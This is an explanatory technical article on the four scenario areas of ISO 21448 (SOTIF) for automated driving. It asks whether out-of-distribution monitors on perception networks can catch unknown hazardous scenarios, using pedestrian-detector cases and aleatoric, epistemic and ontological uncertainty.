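# Unknown Scenarios in ISO 21448, Epistemic Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection

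## The four scenario areas of ISO 21448 and the networks they are applied to

ISO 21448 is an international standard on the hazards that road vehicles' driving functions can cause without malfunctioning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and engineers usually call its subject SOTIF. It covers functions that use complex sensors and algorithms to perceive their surroundings, from emergency braking to full self-driving. Developers sort the situations a function can meet into four areas, according to whether they know of the situation and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in it. Unknown hazardous situations are a particular problem because developers cannot write tests for situations they have not thought of.

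Machine-learning researchers study how to tell when a neural network receives an input unlike those it learned from, which sounds like much the same problem. A component that could do this while the car drives, called a *monitor*, might also warn of unknown hazardous situations. Whether it would depends on how far the two fields mean the same thing by "unknown".

The standard has some legal weight. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that UN Regulation 157, on the type approval of automated lane keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. By their reading, the German rules on autonomous vehicles accept compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

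### How a vehicle without faults can be dangerous

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) notes that a system without such faults can still be dangerous, particularly if it uses machine learning. It may perceive its surroundings wrongly, cope badly with unusual sensor input or make a decision no human would expect. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings, and it does not cover cyberattacks.

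*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives an example of clothing that makes people stand out to human drivers but may hide them from automatic emergency braking. The institute tested three cars from the 2023 model year, which Automotive Dive lists as a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, using a pedestrian dummy in various clothes and under various lighting. A car can drive into a person in a reflective jacket even when its brakes, camera and software all work as built.

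In ISO 21448, a chain of cause and effect leads from such a weakness to an injury. The chain begins with a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of the driving situation that sets off a wrong reaction. Examples are glare, heavy rain and an odd road sign. A triggering condition has this effect only if it activates a *functional insufficiency*, a shortcoming already in the system. ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in the engineers' written specification, such as a list of road signs that omits an uncommon one. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier.

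If the shortcoming is in one element of the system, such as the camera software, that element delivers a wrong result, which ISO calls an *output insufficiency*. The error may go no further because data from another sensor contradict it. If it is not caught, it contributes, alone or together with errors from other elements, to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle. Harm occurs only if the situation is one in which this behaviour can hurt someone and the people involved fail to control it in time.

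ISO gives the example of a car on a highway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception. The output insufficiency would be the nonexistent vehicle in the system's list of objects. The hazardous behaviour is hard braking when the road ahead is clear, which may cause a collision if a lorry is close behind but only frightens the passengers if nobody is.

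Hazardous behaviour can also be a failure to act. Putze and colleagues describe a car following a truck that carries plates of ice on its roof. The hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to increase its distance, which occurs because its sensors can observe the truck's load only poorly. Gaps in a specification also cause such omissions. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a car passing parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden behind one of them. The triggering condition is the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area, and the insufficiency is that the specification of the environment leaves out hidden areas. If the car perceives with a learned model, the training set must therefore contain labelled hidden areas. The paper frames this requirement in terms of ISO/PAS 8800, a companion specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

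Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all build on the term. Defining it by its causes or effects, as the standard's diagrams suggest, would be circular. They instead start from harm, which ISO 26262 defines as injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This reading does not contradict the standard, and it makes the definitions that depend on the term usable.

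### What the standard wants done with each area

In ISO 21448, a *scene* is a snapshot of the road and everything on it. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that connect them and the goals of the driving function. The *operational design domain* (ODD) consists of the conditions for which engineers specify the function, such as road type, speed and weather.

An ODD can be very small. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator, and published it with the full safety argument for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane rural asphalt road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Most commercial functions need a far larger ODD, which leaves more room for scenarios that nobody listed.

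ISO assigns each relevant scenario to one of four areas.

| Area | Scenarios | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk, then improve or restrict the function until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for them, and show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | None |

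The numbering and most of these aims date back to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the provisional specification that the 2022 standard replaced. The 2019 specification used the words "safe" and "unsafe" and included area 4 only for completeness.

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle, since a hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. In the IIHS tests, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Subaru, unlike the other two cars, stopped short of the dummy in every trial but one. In that trial, which used reflective strips under dim light, it still slowed by more than 80%. A scenario with the same jacket on the same road can therefore belong in area 2 for one car and in area 1 for another.

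Scenarios change area as the work goes on. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) states that identifying a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating the hazard moves it from area 2 to area 1. A scenario remains just as dangerous after engineers identify it, until they change the function or forbid its use under those conditions.

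In diagrams of the four areas, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) draws attention to the passage in the standard that makes this distinction. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. A scenario that occurs once a decade and dents a bumper adds as much to an area's size as one that occurs weekly and kills a pedestrian. The purpose of shrinking areas 2 and 3 is therefore to support an argument that the *residual risk*, the risk left over after all the work, is low enough.

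Engineers can make that argument scenario by scenario for area 2 but not for area 3, where the standard relies on statistical testing instead. The testing must include enough varied driving to show with sufficient confidence that the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. Nobody measures area 3 directly, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard contains no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, only a choice of methods for evaluating residual risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the approach presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release. The standard's 2022 edition partly addresses this with a new clause on monitoring vehicles in the field after release and reopening the analysis when something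 unforeseen happens.

The 2022 edition is still in force, though ISO marks it "to be revised". DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body's entry for the revision, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached stage 20.20 on 3 July 2026, an early stage in which the responsible committee has begun to study a working draft. So far, the scope registered for the new edition has the same wording as the old one.

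### What a perception network does

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A *perception network* is a neural network that turns those numbers into a description of the scene, usually a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian". SMIRK uses YOLO, a widely used perception network that divides the image into cells, predicts boxes for each cell and discards boxes that overlap too much with a better one. Its developers feed it many images in which the pedestrians already have boxes around them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes match the given ones. Nobody programs in a description of what a pedestrian looks like.

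The *training distribution* is the mix those images come from, meaning which kinds of image occur and how often. SMIRK's is easy to describe because a simulator generated all of it. Its pedestrians are men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and sweatshirts, and male road workers. Collections of real street images are much richer and harder to describe, but they too contain mostly ordinary traffic and very little that is rare. A network still produces an output for an image outside its training distribution, whether good or bad, because its arithmetic runs on any grid of numbers.

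The network gives each box a *confidence score*, typically between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly its calculation favours an object being there. The developers pick a threshold, and the system drops the boxes below it. The basic method does not guarantee that a box with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. ISO already warned in the 2019 specification about wrong values that a subsystem reports with high confidence. Designers can have the system ignore low-confidence values, but this does not stop high-confidence errors from affecting the braking.

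In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object that the car would hit in under four seconds. The software then passes the latest camera image to the network. If the network finds a pedestrian, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject physically implausible detections such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. The second model is a monitor in the sense introduced above, because it scores each image at runtime and flags those whose score crosses a threshold.

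The car can fail to brake for a person, or it can brake for something that isn't a person, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rate the first failure as more severe but the second as much harder to control, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian but cannot counteract an emergency stop. Under their limits, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. They count false detections per image because there is no sensible way to count the places in an image where the network correctly found nothing.

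### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor makes an error when it lets a dangerous case through (a *miss*) or flags a harmless one (a *false alarm*). The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous cases it misses, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose a monitor scores nine images, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. The network's output is dangerously wrong on four of them, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five are harmless and score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the monitor flags three of the four dangerous images and one of the five harmless ones, so the miss rate is 25% and the false alarm rate is 20%. With a threshold of 0.25, it flags all four dangerous images but also three of the harmless ones, which raises the false alarm rate to 60%.

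Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also raises more false alarms, so researchers often report one number that covers all thresholds, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly picked dangerous case scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. The nine images form 20 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless image, and the dangerous image scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

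An AUROC of 0.8 may not be good enough for SMIRK, which has to process at least ten images a second. At ten harmless images a second, a false alarm rate of 20% produces two false alarms every second. Their effect depends on what the car does with a flag. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), the system discards any detection that looks too uncertain, so every false alarm is a real car that is left out of the data sent to the path-planning software. Patel and Jung also stress that AUROC measures how well a score separates right from wrong detections, not whether any particular threshold keeps the errors within a required limit.

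### Four cases for a pedestrian detector

The following four hypothetical cases involve a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking. Its engineers keep a list of the scenarios they have identified, and its network has a set of training images. The cases show how the list and the images can agree or disagree.

| Case | What the camera meets | On the engineers' list | In the training data |
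|---|---|---|---|
| A | A pedestrian at dusk | Yes | Yes |
| B | A person in an animal costume | No | No |
| C | Glare at a tunnel exit | Yes | Hardly |
| D | A person printed on the back of a bus | No | Yes |

Case A is very familiar, since poor light has been a known difficulty for years, but whether it belongs in area 1 or area 2 depends on the car, and nobody can put it in area 1 without testing. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with pedestrian braking over all light conditions, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Tests by the American motoring association AAA suggest that manufacturers have since improved these systems. The share of night-time impacts avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

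In case B, a person dressed as a bear crosses the road on the way home from a carnival. If the network still outputs a pedestrian, the scenario belongs in area 4 and will go unnoticed. If it does not, the scenario belongs in area 3. A detector trained to ignore animals may be more likely to miss this person. Borg and colleagues, for example, count braking for an animal as ghost braking and assume that a separate function handles large animals.

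The engineers in case C listed "glare at tunnel exit" early on as a textbook triggering condition. The network was nevertheless trained on very few images of it, because a drive through a tunnel gives minutes of ordinary images and perhaps a second of glare. The scenario belongs in area 2 until a test shows that the car can handle it.

In case D, by contrast, the training data includes street recordings of buses with life-size people in their advertisements, but nobody thought to list these buses as a hazard. The network labels a pictured person "pedestrian" with a high confidence score. A radar check like SMIRK's would not help much, since the bus is a large solid object. The car brakes hard behind a bus that is only slowing down for its stop, and the driver behind the car has no reason to expect this. The scenario is in area 3 for this car, although the network was trained on such pictures.

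## Unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle or to the network

Neither the bear costume nor the bus advertisement is on the engineers' list, so both are unknown in the sense of ISO 21448. Machine-learning researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Of the two, only the costume is missing from the training data and therefore OOD. Several works on automated driving nevertheless treat area 3 and OOD inputs as much the same thing.

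### Works that link area 3 to OOD inputs

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, make the link in a single sentence about what the standard expects. They give samples from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown unsafe, and samples from outside the ODD as an example of the known unsafe. They write "scenarios/inputs", as if the two words were interchangeable. These are only examples, though, and the paper does not rely on OOD detection alone. Its review of runtime monitors has a separate group for errors on inputs that resemble the training data. The example for the known unsafe is also much narrower than area 2, which includes known hazards inside the ODD, such as glare at a tunnel exit for any function meant for roads with tunnels.

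Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, reason that driving in an environment unlike the training data is a major hazard under SOTIF. They conclude that the SOTIF process should produce a safety requirement for a "supervisor", a monitor that rejects such inputs. They also treat two terms as equivalent, writing of "unknown unknowns, or unknown unsafe states as defined in the SOTIF specification". Their experiments do not test this equivalence, because they measure how well a supervisor separates two collections of small images of everyday objects. The extended version, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, associates unknown states with scenarios that the system cannot handle. Being beyond the system's capability is different from being unlike the training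 data, since a network may handle an unfamiliar input well.

Henne, Gansloser and colleagues make a more modest claim in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. They expect OOD awareness to reduce risk by "decreasing the space of unknown unsafe scenarios", which would make area 3 smaller without emptying it. They want it combined with calibrated confidence scores, which match how often the network is right.

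If a monitor flags the bear costume and the car slows down in response, the vehicle no longer behaves hazardously. The standard's definitions suggest that the scenario then moves from area 3 to area 4, because the engineers still do not know about it. It moves to area 1 only when somebody looks at the flagged image and adds the scenario to the list.

### Whose knowledge counts

In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Madala and Do objected that people usually read "unknown" in ISO 21448 only from the engineers' point of view. That reading fits the standard well enough. In ISO's 2021 draft, an insufficiency of specification can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", which suggests that "unknown" means unknown to the developers, who learn more as they work. Madala and Do argue that the vehicle and each learned model in it also have their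 own unknowns, which may differ from the engineers'.

They treat all three as "intelligent agents" with a body of knowledge. For a network, "knowledge" is shorthand for what its training enables it to recognise. The set *U* contains all knowledge there is, *K* the part an agent possesses and *N* the rest, so *U* = *K* ∪ *N*. The possessed part divides further into *K* = *D* ∪ *I*. Direct knowledge *D* is what the agent can easily grasp on seeing an object, action or event. Indirect knowledge *I* is what it can infer from *D*:

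*I* = { *f*(*x*) | *x* ∈ *P*(*D*) and *g*(*f*(*x*)) ∈ {valid, invalid} }

Here *P*(*D*) is the set of all subsets of *D*, so *x* is any selection of things the agent knows directly. The function *f* gives the inference from that selection, and *g* classifies the inference as valid or invalid. By this definition, wrong conclusions count as knowledge too.

An agent can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to identify what it encounters. There are four combinations of having or lacking the knowledge and making or missing the identification, shown here with Madala and Do's examples for a learned model.

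| | Within the agent's knowledge | Outside the agent's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | *Known known*: an object that the model recognises correctly | *Known unknown*: an input on which a runtime monitor finds the model uncertain |
| Not identified | *Unknown known*: a pedestrian whom the model detects in one frame and misses in the next | *Unknown unknown*: a pedestrian in a type of clothing absent from the training data |

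For the vehicle, they imagine a car with cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera networks miss, but the software prioritizes the cameras, so the car ignores the detection. This is an unknown known because the car had the correct information. Unexpected snow is an unknown unknown for a car whose developers never prepared it for snow because the region gets so little.

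The engineers' unknown known is a detector that works poorly for people of a certain race. The engineers know that people differ in race, but they assumed the detector would work for everyone, an invalid inference in the sense of *I*. Their unknown unknown is a pedestrian in a reflective costume whom the car hits. Madala and Do gave this example four years before the IIHS published its tests of reflective clothing. An engineer who has read those results can now add such clothing to the list, although nothing about the clothing or the cars has changed.

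The classification depends on whether it is made for the engineers, the vehicle or the network. Pedestrians are unknown to a network that detects only traffic signs, but known to a car that also has a pedestrian detector. When a network detects an object in one frame and misses it in the next, the object is an unknown known for the network, while the cause may be an unknown unknown for the engineers.

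ISO 21448 uses "unknown" for both unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. The bus advertisement looks like an unknown known, since any engineer knows that buses carry pictures of people and that the detector responds to human shapes, but nobody has connected the two facts. Careful analysis could find this hazard without any driving, whereas engineers usually have to encounter an unknown unknown on the road before they can identify it.

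### The engineers' list and the training data

The four cases of the pedestrian detector fill a table with one axis for the engineers and one for the network.

| | In the training data | Missing from the training data, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| On the engineers' list | A: pedestrian at dusk (area 1 or 2) | C: glare at a tunnel exit (area 2 until tested) |
| Not on the engineers' list | D: person printed on a bus (area 3) | B: person in an animal costume (area 3 or 4) |

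Area 3 is in the bottom row and OOD inputs are in the right-hand column, so they overlap only in the cell with case B. A monitor that flags the tunnel glare is useful, but the engineers already knew about that hazard. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs cannot be expected to flag the bus.

The two axes are also described in different terms. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an *ODD distribution*, which people describe by weather, road features, traffic participants and the like, from a *sensor data distribution* of pixels or laser points. Engineers write their list in the terms of the first, while a network receives data from the second. A new camera can shift the pixels even if nothing on the road changes. Conversely, a person in a bear costume may be new to the engineers' list but look much like a large man in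 a brown coat in the pixels.

Even a scenario that is unknown to both the engineers and the network can fall in either the hazardous or the non-hazardous area of ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop and that the network has never seen. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also means "stop", the car stops and no hazard arises.

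Similarly, a bear costume may be missing from the training data of two cars. If only the first car's network detects the wearer as a pedestrian, the costume is in area 4 for that car and in area 3 for the second. The same out-of-distribution flag would be a false alarm in the first car and a success in the second.

### One scenario and many inputs

Each entry on the engineers' list is a scenario, which lasts for some time and involves the whole vehicle. A perception network typically takes as input one camera frame or one *point cloud*, the points a lidar measures in a single sweep. At ten images a second, a ten-second scenario contains 100 camera inputs, and a monitor like the one in SMIRK scores each image separately.

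All 100 frames may be ordinary although the scenario is not. Suppose a driver ahead has missed a motorway exit and reverses along the lane towards it. Each frame shows the back of a car on a motorway, which is one of the most common sights in any driving dataset. The danger is in the change from frame to frame, which a single-frame monitor does not measure. Conversely, a wet leaf that blows across the lens produces a very strange frame in the middle of an uneventful drive.

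The network's output can also vary within a scenario even when the images barely change. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that a network detects only sporadically over a short video, or with widely varying confidence. It is then unclear how many frames must be flagged for the scenario to count as identified.

A monitor's miss rate per image is a poor guide to its miss rate per scenario unless someone also measures how its errors cluster. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of dangerous frames and 1% of harmless ones, and the car reacts if the monitor flags any of the ten frames in a second. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the monitor would catch 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of the dangerous seconds and raise a false alarm in about 10% of the harmless ones. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a monitor that misses one will probably miss the next, and the share of dangerous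 seconds it catches could be much closer to 30%.

### The argument for a monitor

For a monitor to catch area 3 by detecting unfamiliar inputs, four premises have to be true.

1. A scenario unknown to the engineers is missing from the training data.
2. An input missing from the training data receives a high uncertainty or OOD score.
3. High scores mark the inputs on which the network is wrong.
4. A flag at a usable threshold brings a safe response in time.

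Therefore a monitor catches area 3.

The first premise concerns people and their data, and the second concerns the method of scoring. There are early reasons for caution about the second. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aerospace, rail and car industries, describes OOD monitors as a research topic whose reliability nobody can guarantee. Abrecht and colleagues add that some uncertainty may be impossible to quantify at the level of the model, such as ontological uncertainty, which is ignorance of something the model cannot represent.

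The third premise is needed because the first two give every unknown scenario a high score, including those in area 4. Without a connection between scores and errors, the car would react to every person in a costume whom the network had detected correctly, and engineers would soon have to raise the threshold. The fourth premise concerns what the rest of the car does with a flag and how much time it has to do it.

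Each premise can be true of some scenarios and false of others, and the argument covers only the scenarios for which all four are true. If each premise held for 80% of the scenarios that satisfied the previous ones, the argument would cover 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of area 3. A monitor might still flag some of the remaining 59%, since a picture on a bus could get a high score because of an odd reflection, but the argument would give no reason to expect it.

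### Unlisted scenarios in the training data

Premise 1 is nearly true of a system like SMIRK, since somebody had to model every type of pedestrian in its simulated training images. An animal costume that nobody thought of cannot appear in them, although the simulator may combine familiar elements in ways nobody planned.

The premise also holds for things that did not exist when the cameras were recording. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and many detection datasets do not include. A network would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

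Madala and Do come close to asserting premise 1 in general. They argue that if engineers do not know that some element of the ODD occurs in a region, it remains an unknown unknown for the vehicle and the network too, because nobody designed for it. They concede that a network may produce the right output for an input it was never trained on, but their reasoning leaves out the possibility that the element is in the training images anyway.

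The people printed on buses are in the data because a camera on a city street records whatever passes. Developers want this. Abrecht and colleagues consider it impossible to specify a road scene down to its pixels, so they want data collection to pick up random details that nobody specified. They suggest recording in varied real-world conditions instead of on a test track or in a simulator. Premise 1 becomes less true the more closely developers follow this advice.

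Data can also come from fleets of production vehicles. Reichenbächer and colleagues use such data to model driving scenarios statistically. If a thousand cars each record ten images a second for one hour a day, they produce 36 million images a day, and a person who spent one second on each would need 10,000 hours to view them. Developers have to leave much of the selection, and often the labelling, to algorithms, so a scenario can enter the training data without any engineer having seen it.

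A bus with people printed on it can still cause errors when it appears in the training data, because a network learns from the labels as well as the images. If annotators drew boxes around the printed people and called them pedestrians, training strengthens the response that makes the car brake. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the test counts this response as correct. Abrecht and colleagues warn that bad labels can introduce systematic errors into a network and also make its evaluation unreliable. An OOD detector working as intended would not flag the problem, because it would give the bus a low score.

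Counting everything in the dataset as known does not save premise 1. Engineers who have an image of the bus but have never looked at it have the information but have not identified the hazard, so the scenario stays in area 3. Delseny and colleagues do argue that developers must treat the dataset as part of the specification, because words alone cannot completely define a concept such as "pedestrian". "A person going on foot", for example, leaves out someone in a wheelchair. But they also note that a dataset may introduce unexpected behaviour.

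A better reply is that premise 1 has exceptions, but they don't matter much. Annotators label most scenes correctly, so a network usually handles what is in its training data, whether or not an engineer has listed it. Most unlisted scenarios in the data would therefore be in area 4. A scenario common enough to appear in recordings will also probably appear in test drives, where engineers can notice the hazard and move the scenario to area 2. The scenarios left in area 3 would mostly be ones like the bear costume, which are missing from both the list and the data.

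*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes evidence that could support part of this reply. It defines unknowns relative to the dataset, not by what engineers have thought of. *Known unknowns* are new examples so similar to known ones that developers can derive their labels automatically, such as a mirror image of a pedestrian. *Unknown unknowns* are all other new examples. A *coverage argument* would then show that safety-relevant cases are very probably either in the data or known unknowns, so that errors on the remaining cases do not affect safety. An OOD monitor would have almost nothing important to catch if this argument were complete, but even a partial argument would at least indicate how much of the danger lies outside the data, where a monitor could help.

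The reply is probably right about the number of scenarios, but SOTIF is concerned with risk. A car in a city may follow a bus with life-size pictures of people on it every week and meet a person in a bear costume once in its working life, if ever. A few unlisted scenarios inside the data could therefore carry more risk than many outside it. Test drives will not reliably expose these scenarios either. The car in case D brakes hard only when the picture is at a certain size and angle while the bus is slowing down, and a test driver may attribute a single incident to the traffic.

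Developers can reduce the number of exceptions by searching their recordings for recurring things that are not on the list. A search for boxes labelled "pedestrian" inside boxes labelled "bus" would quickly find the advertisements, but it would also return some real passengers at the windows. This works only for properties somebody has thought to label, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the properties of the world that matter.

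## Aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty in the four areas

Premise 2 of the argument for a monitor is that an input missing from the training data gets a high uncertainty or OOD score. How plausible this is depends on which kind of uncertainty the score measures. Most machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds, randomness and lack of knowledge, and count anything new as lack of knowledge. Some safety engineers add a third kind for things that nobody has thought of, and doubt that equipment inside the car can handle it.

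### Randomness and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness and would remain even with more data of the same kind. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about "kichwa", which means "head".

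A single probability does not show how much of each kind of uncertainty lies behind it. In another example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, one person knows that a coin is fair, while another has no idea whether it favours heads or tails, or how strongly. Both give heads a probability of one half. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's score of 0.5 may come from an image too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a pedestrian, or from a sharp image of something that rarely appeared in the training data.

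ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to seventeenth-century philosophical papers. Earthquake researchers have used them since the 1980s to estimate how strongly the ground may shake, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) dates the terms' popularity in machine learning to work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017.

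Carmakers use the two terms as well. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe BMW's safety argument for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They call the sudden appearance of a pedestrian in the lane aleatoric, because collecting data does not make it less likely. Their epistemic example is the diameter of the wheels, which the car needs to calculate its speed. The estimate of the diameter is rough after the car starts and becomes more precise with every measurement.

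### Two planets and a third

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, argue that automated driving needs a third category, ontological uncertainty, in addition to the widely accepted aleatoric and epistemic categories. They start from the models people make of the world, which may be equations, diagrams or ideas in an engineer's head.

Their example is a universe with only two planets. One astronomer models it with Newton's laws, which give each planet's exact position at any time. Another records how often each planet is in each region of space, which gives only probabilities. A planet's position at a given moment is therefore subject to aleatoric uncertainty in the second model but not in the first, although both models describe the same planets.

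Suppose the planets are lumpy and the first astronomer treats each one as a single point. Newton's laws still hold, but the predictions are slightly off until somebody measures how the mass is distributed. The other astronomer's frequencies are also slightly off because they come from a limited number of observations, and each new observation improves them. Both errors are epistemic. Gansch and Adee equate epistemic uncertainty with the *known unknown*, since the astronomers know what information they are missing.

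One day the planets leave their predicted paths because a third planet is pulling on them. Neither astronomer's model includes a third planet, so both have to rebuild their models. Gansch and Adee call this *ontological* uncertainty, a state of complete ignorance about a relevant aspect of the system, and equate it with the *unknown unknown*. As a rule of thumb, epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct at all. They admit that the boundary is blurred, since an astronomer who had never suspected that planets could be lumpy might be as surprised by the lumps as by another planet.

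In a car project, the organisation that develops the vehicle observes the road and its test cars, builds models of both, and changes the vehicle accordingly. Uncertainty in this account is therefore primarily the developers' uncertainty, like "unknown" in ISO 21448. Madala and Do also use the terms known and unknown unknowns, but apply them separately to the engineers, the vehicle and the network.

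Gansch and Adee apply their three kinds to a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. With invented numbers, they assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something the developers have not thought of. This mix is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the developers' doubt about how the classifier performs, for which they set aside 5% of the cars and pedestrians. The unknown 10% are the ontological part. The classifier reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars, 4.5% of the pedestrians and 70% of the unknown objects. Multiplied out, missed cars make up 2.7% of all objects, missed pedestrians 1.35% and missed unknown objects 7%. Almost two thirds of the missed objects are therefore ones that nobody had thought of. (The probabilities for unknown objects add up to only 0.9, probably by a slip, so the share could be a little higher.)

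Developers cannot arrive at the 10% figure simply by counting objects they do not know about. In his later thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) has experts estimate it subjectively. Developers who enter such an estimate in their analysis are no longer completely ignorant, because they know that unfamiliar objects exist and roughly how often to expect them, but not what they are.

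### Four ways to deal with uncertainty

Gansch and Adee group the ways of dealing with uncertainty under four headings, which they adapt from an older classification for faults.

| Means | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prevention | A simple architecture; a smaller ODD |
| Removal | Safety analysis during development; observation of vehicles in the field |
| Tolerance | Sensors with overlapping fields of view; networks that output their epistemic uncertainty |
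| Forecasting | An estimate of the remaining uncertainty before release |

A monitor is a form of tolerance, because it is meant to limit the consequences of a gap in knowledge without closing the gap. Gansch and Adee consider tolerance necessary for unforeseen scenarios, but write that it can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because developers can build only a limited amount of knowledge into a vehicle. They expect more from removal during use, in which the organisation learns from cars on the road and changes the model. The developers' models have no entry for area 3 scenarios, so on this account the uncertainty in area 3 is mainly ontological. A monitor would then be poorly suited to area 3, where engineers most want its help.

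Adee gives the example of Volvo's large-animal detection system, which failed to detect kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. If the developers' model is merely imprecise, they can refine it by adjusting its parameters. If the model does not include hopping animals at all, they need to change the model itself, which Adee calls rediscovery.

The uncertainty in area 3 is only partly ontological. Adee lists three sorts of unknown scenario. In the first, developers know the triggering condition but not how the system responds to it. In the second, they do not know the triggering condition. In the third, known conditions combine into an unknown one, as when dense traffic and partly hidden vehicles occur together. Only a triggering condition that nobody knows is clearly ontological. If developers lack only the system's response, they know what to test, so the scenario is a known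 unknown. By this list, untested glare at a tunnel exit would count as unknown, although the four cases of the pedestrian detector put it in area 2.

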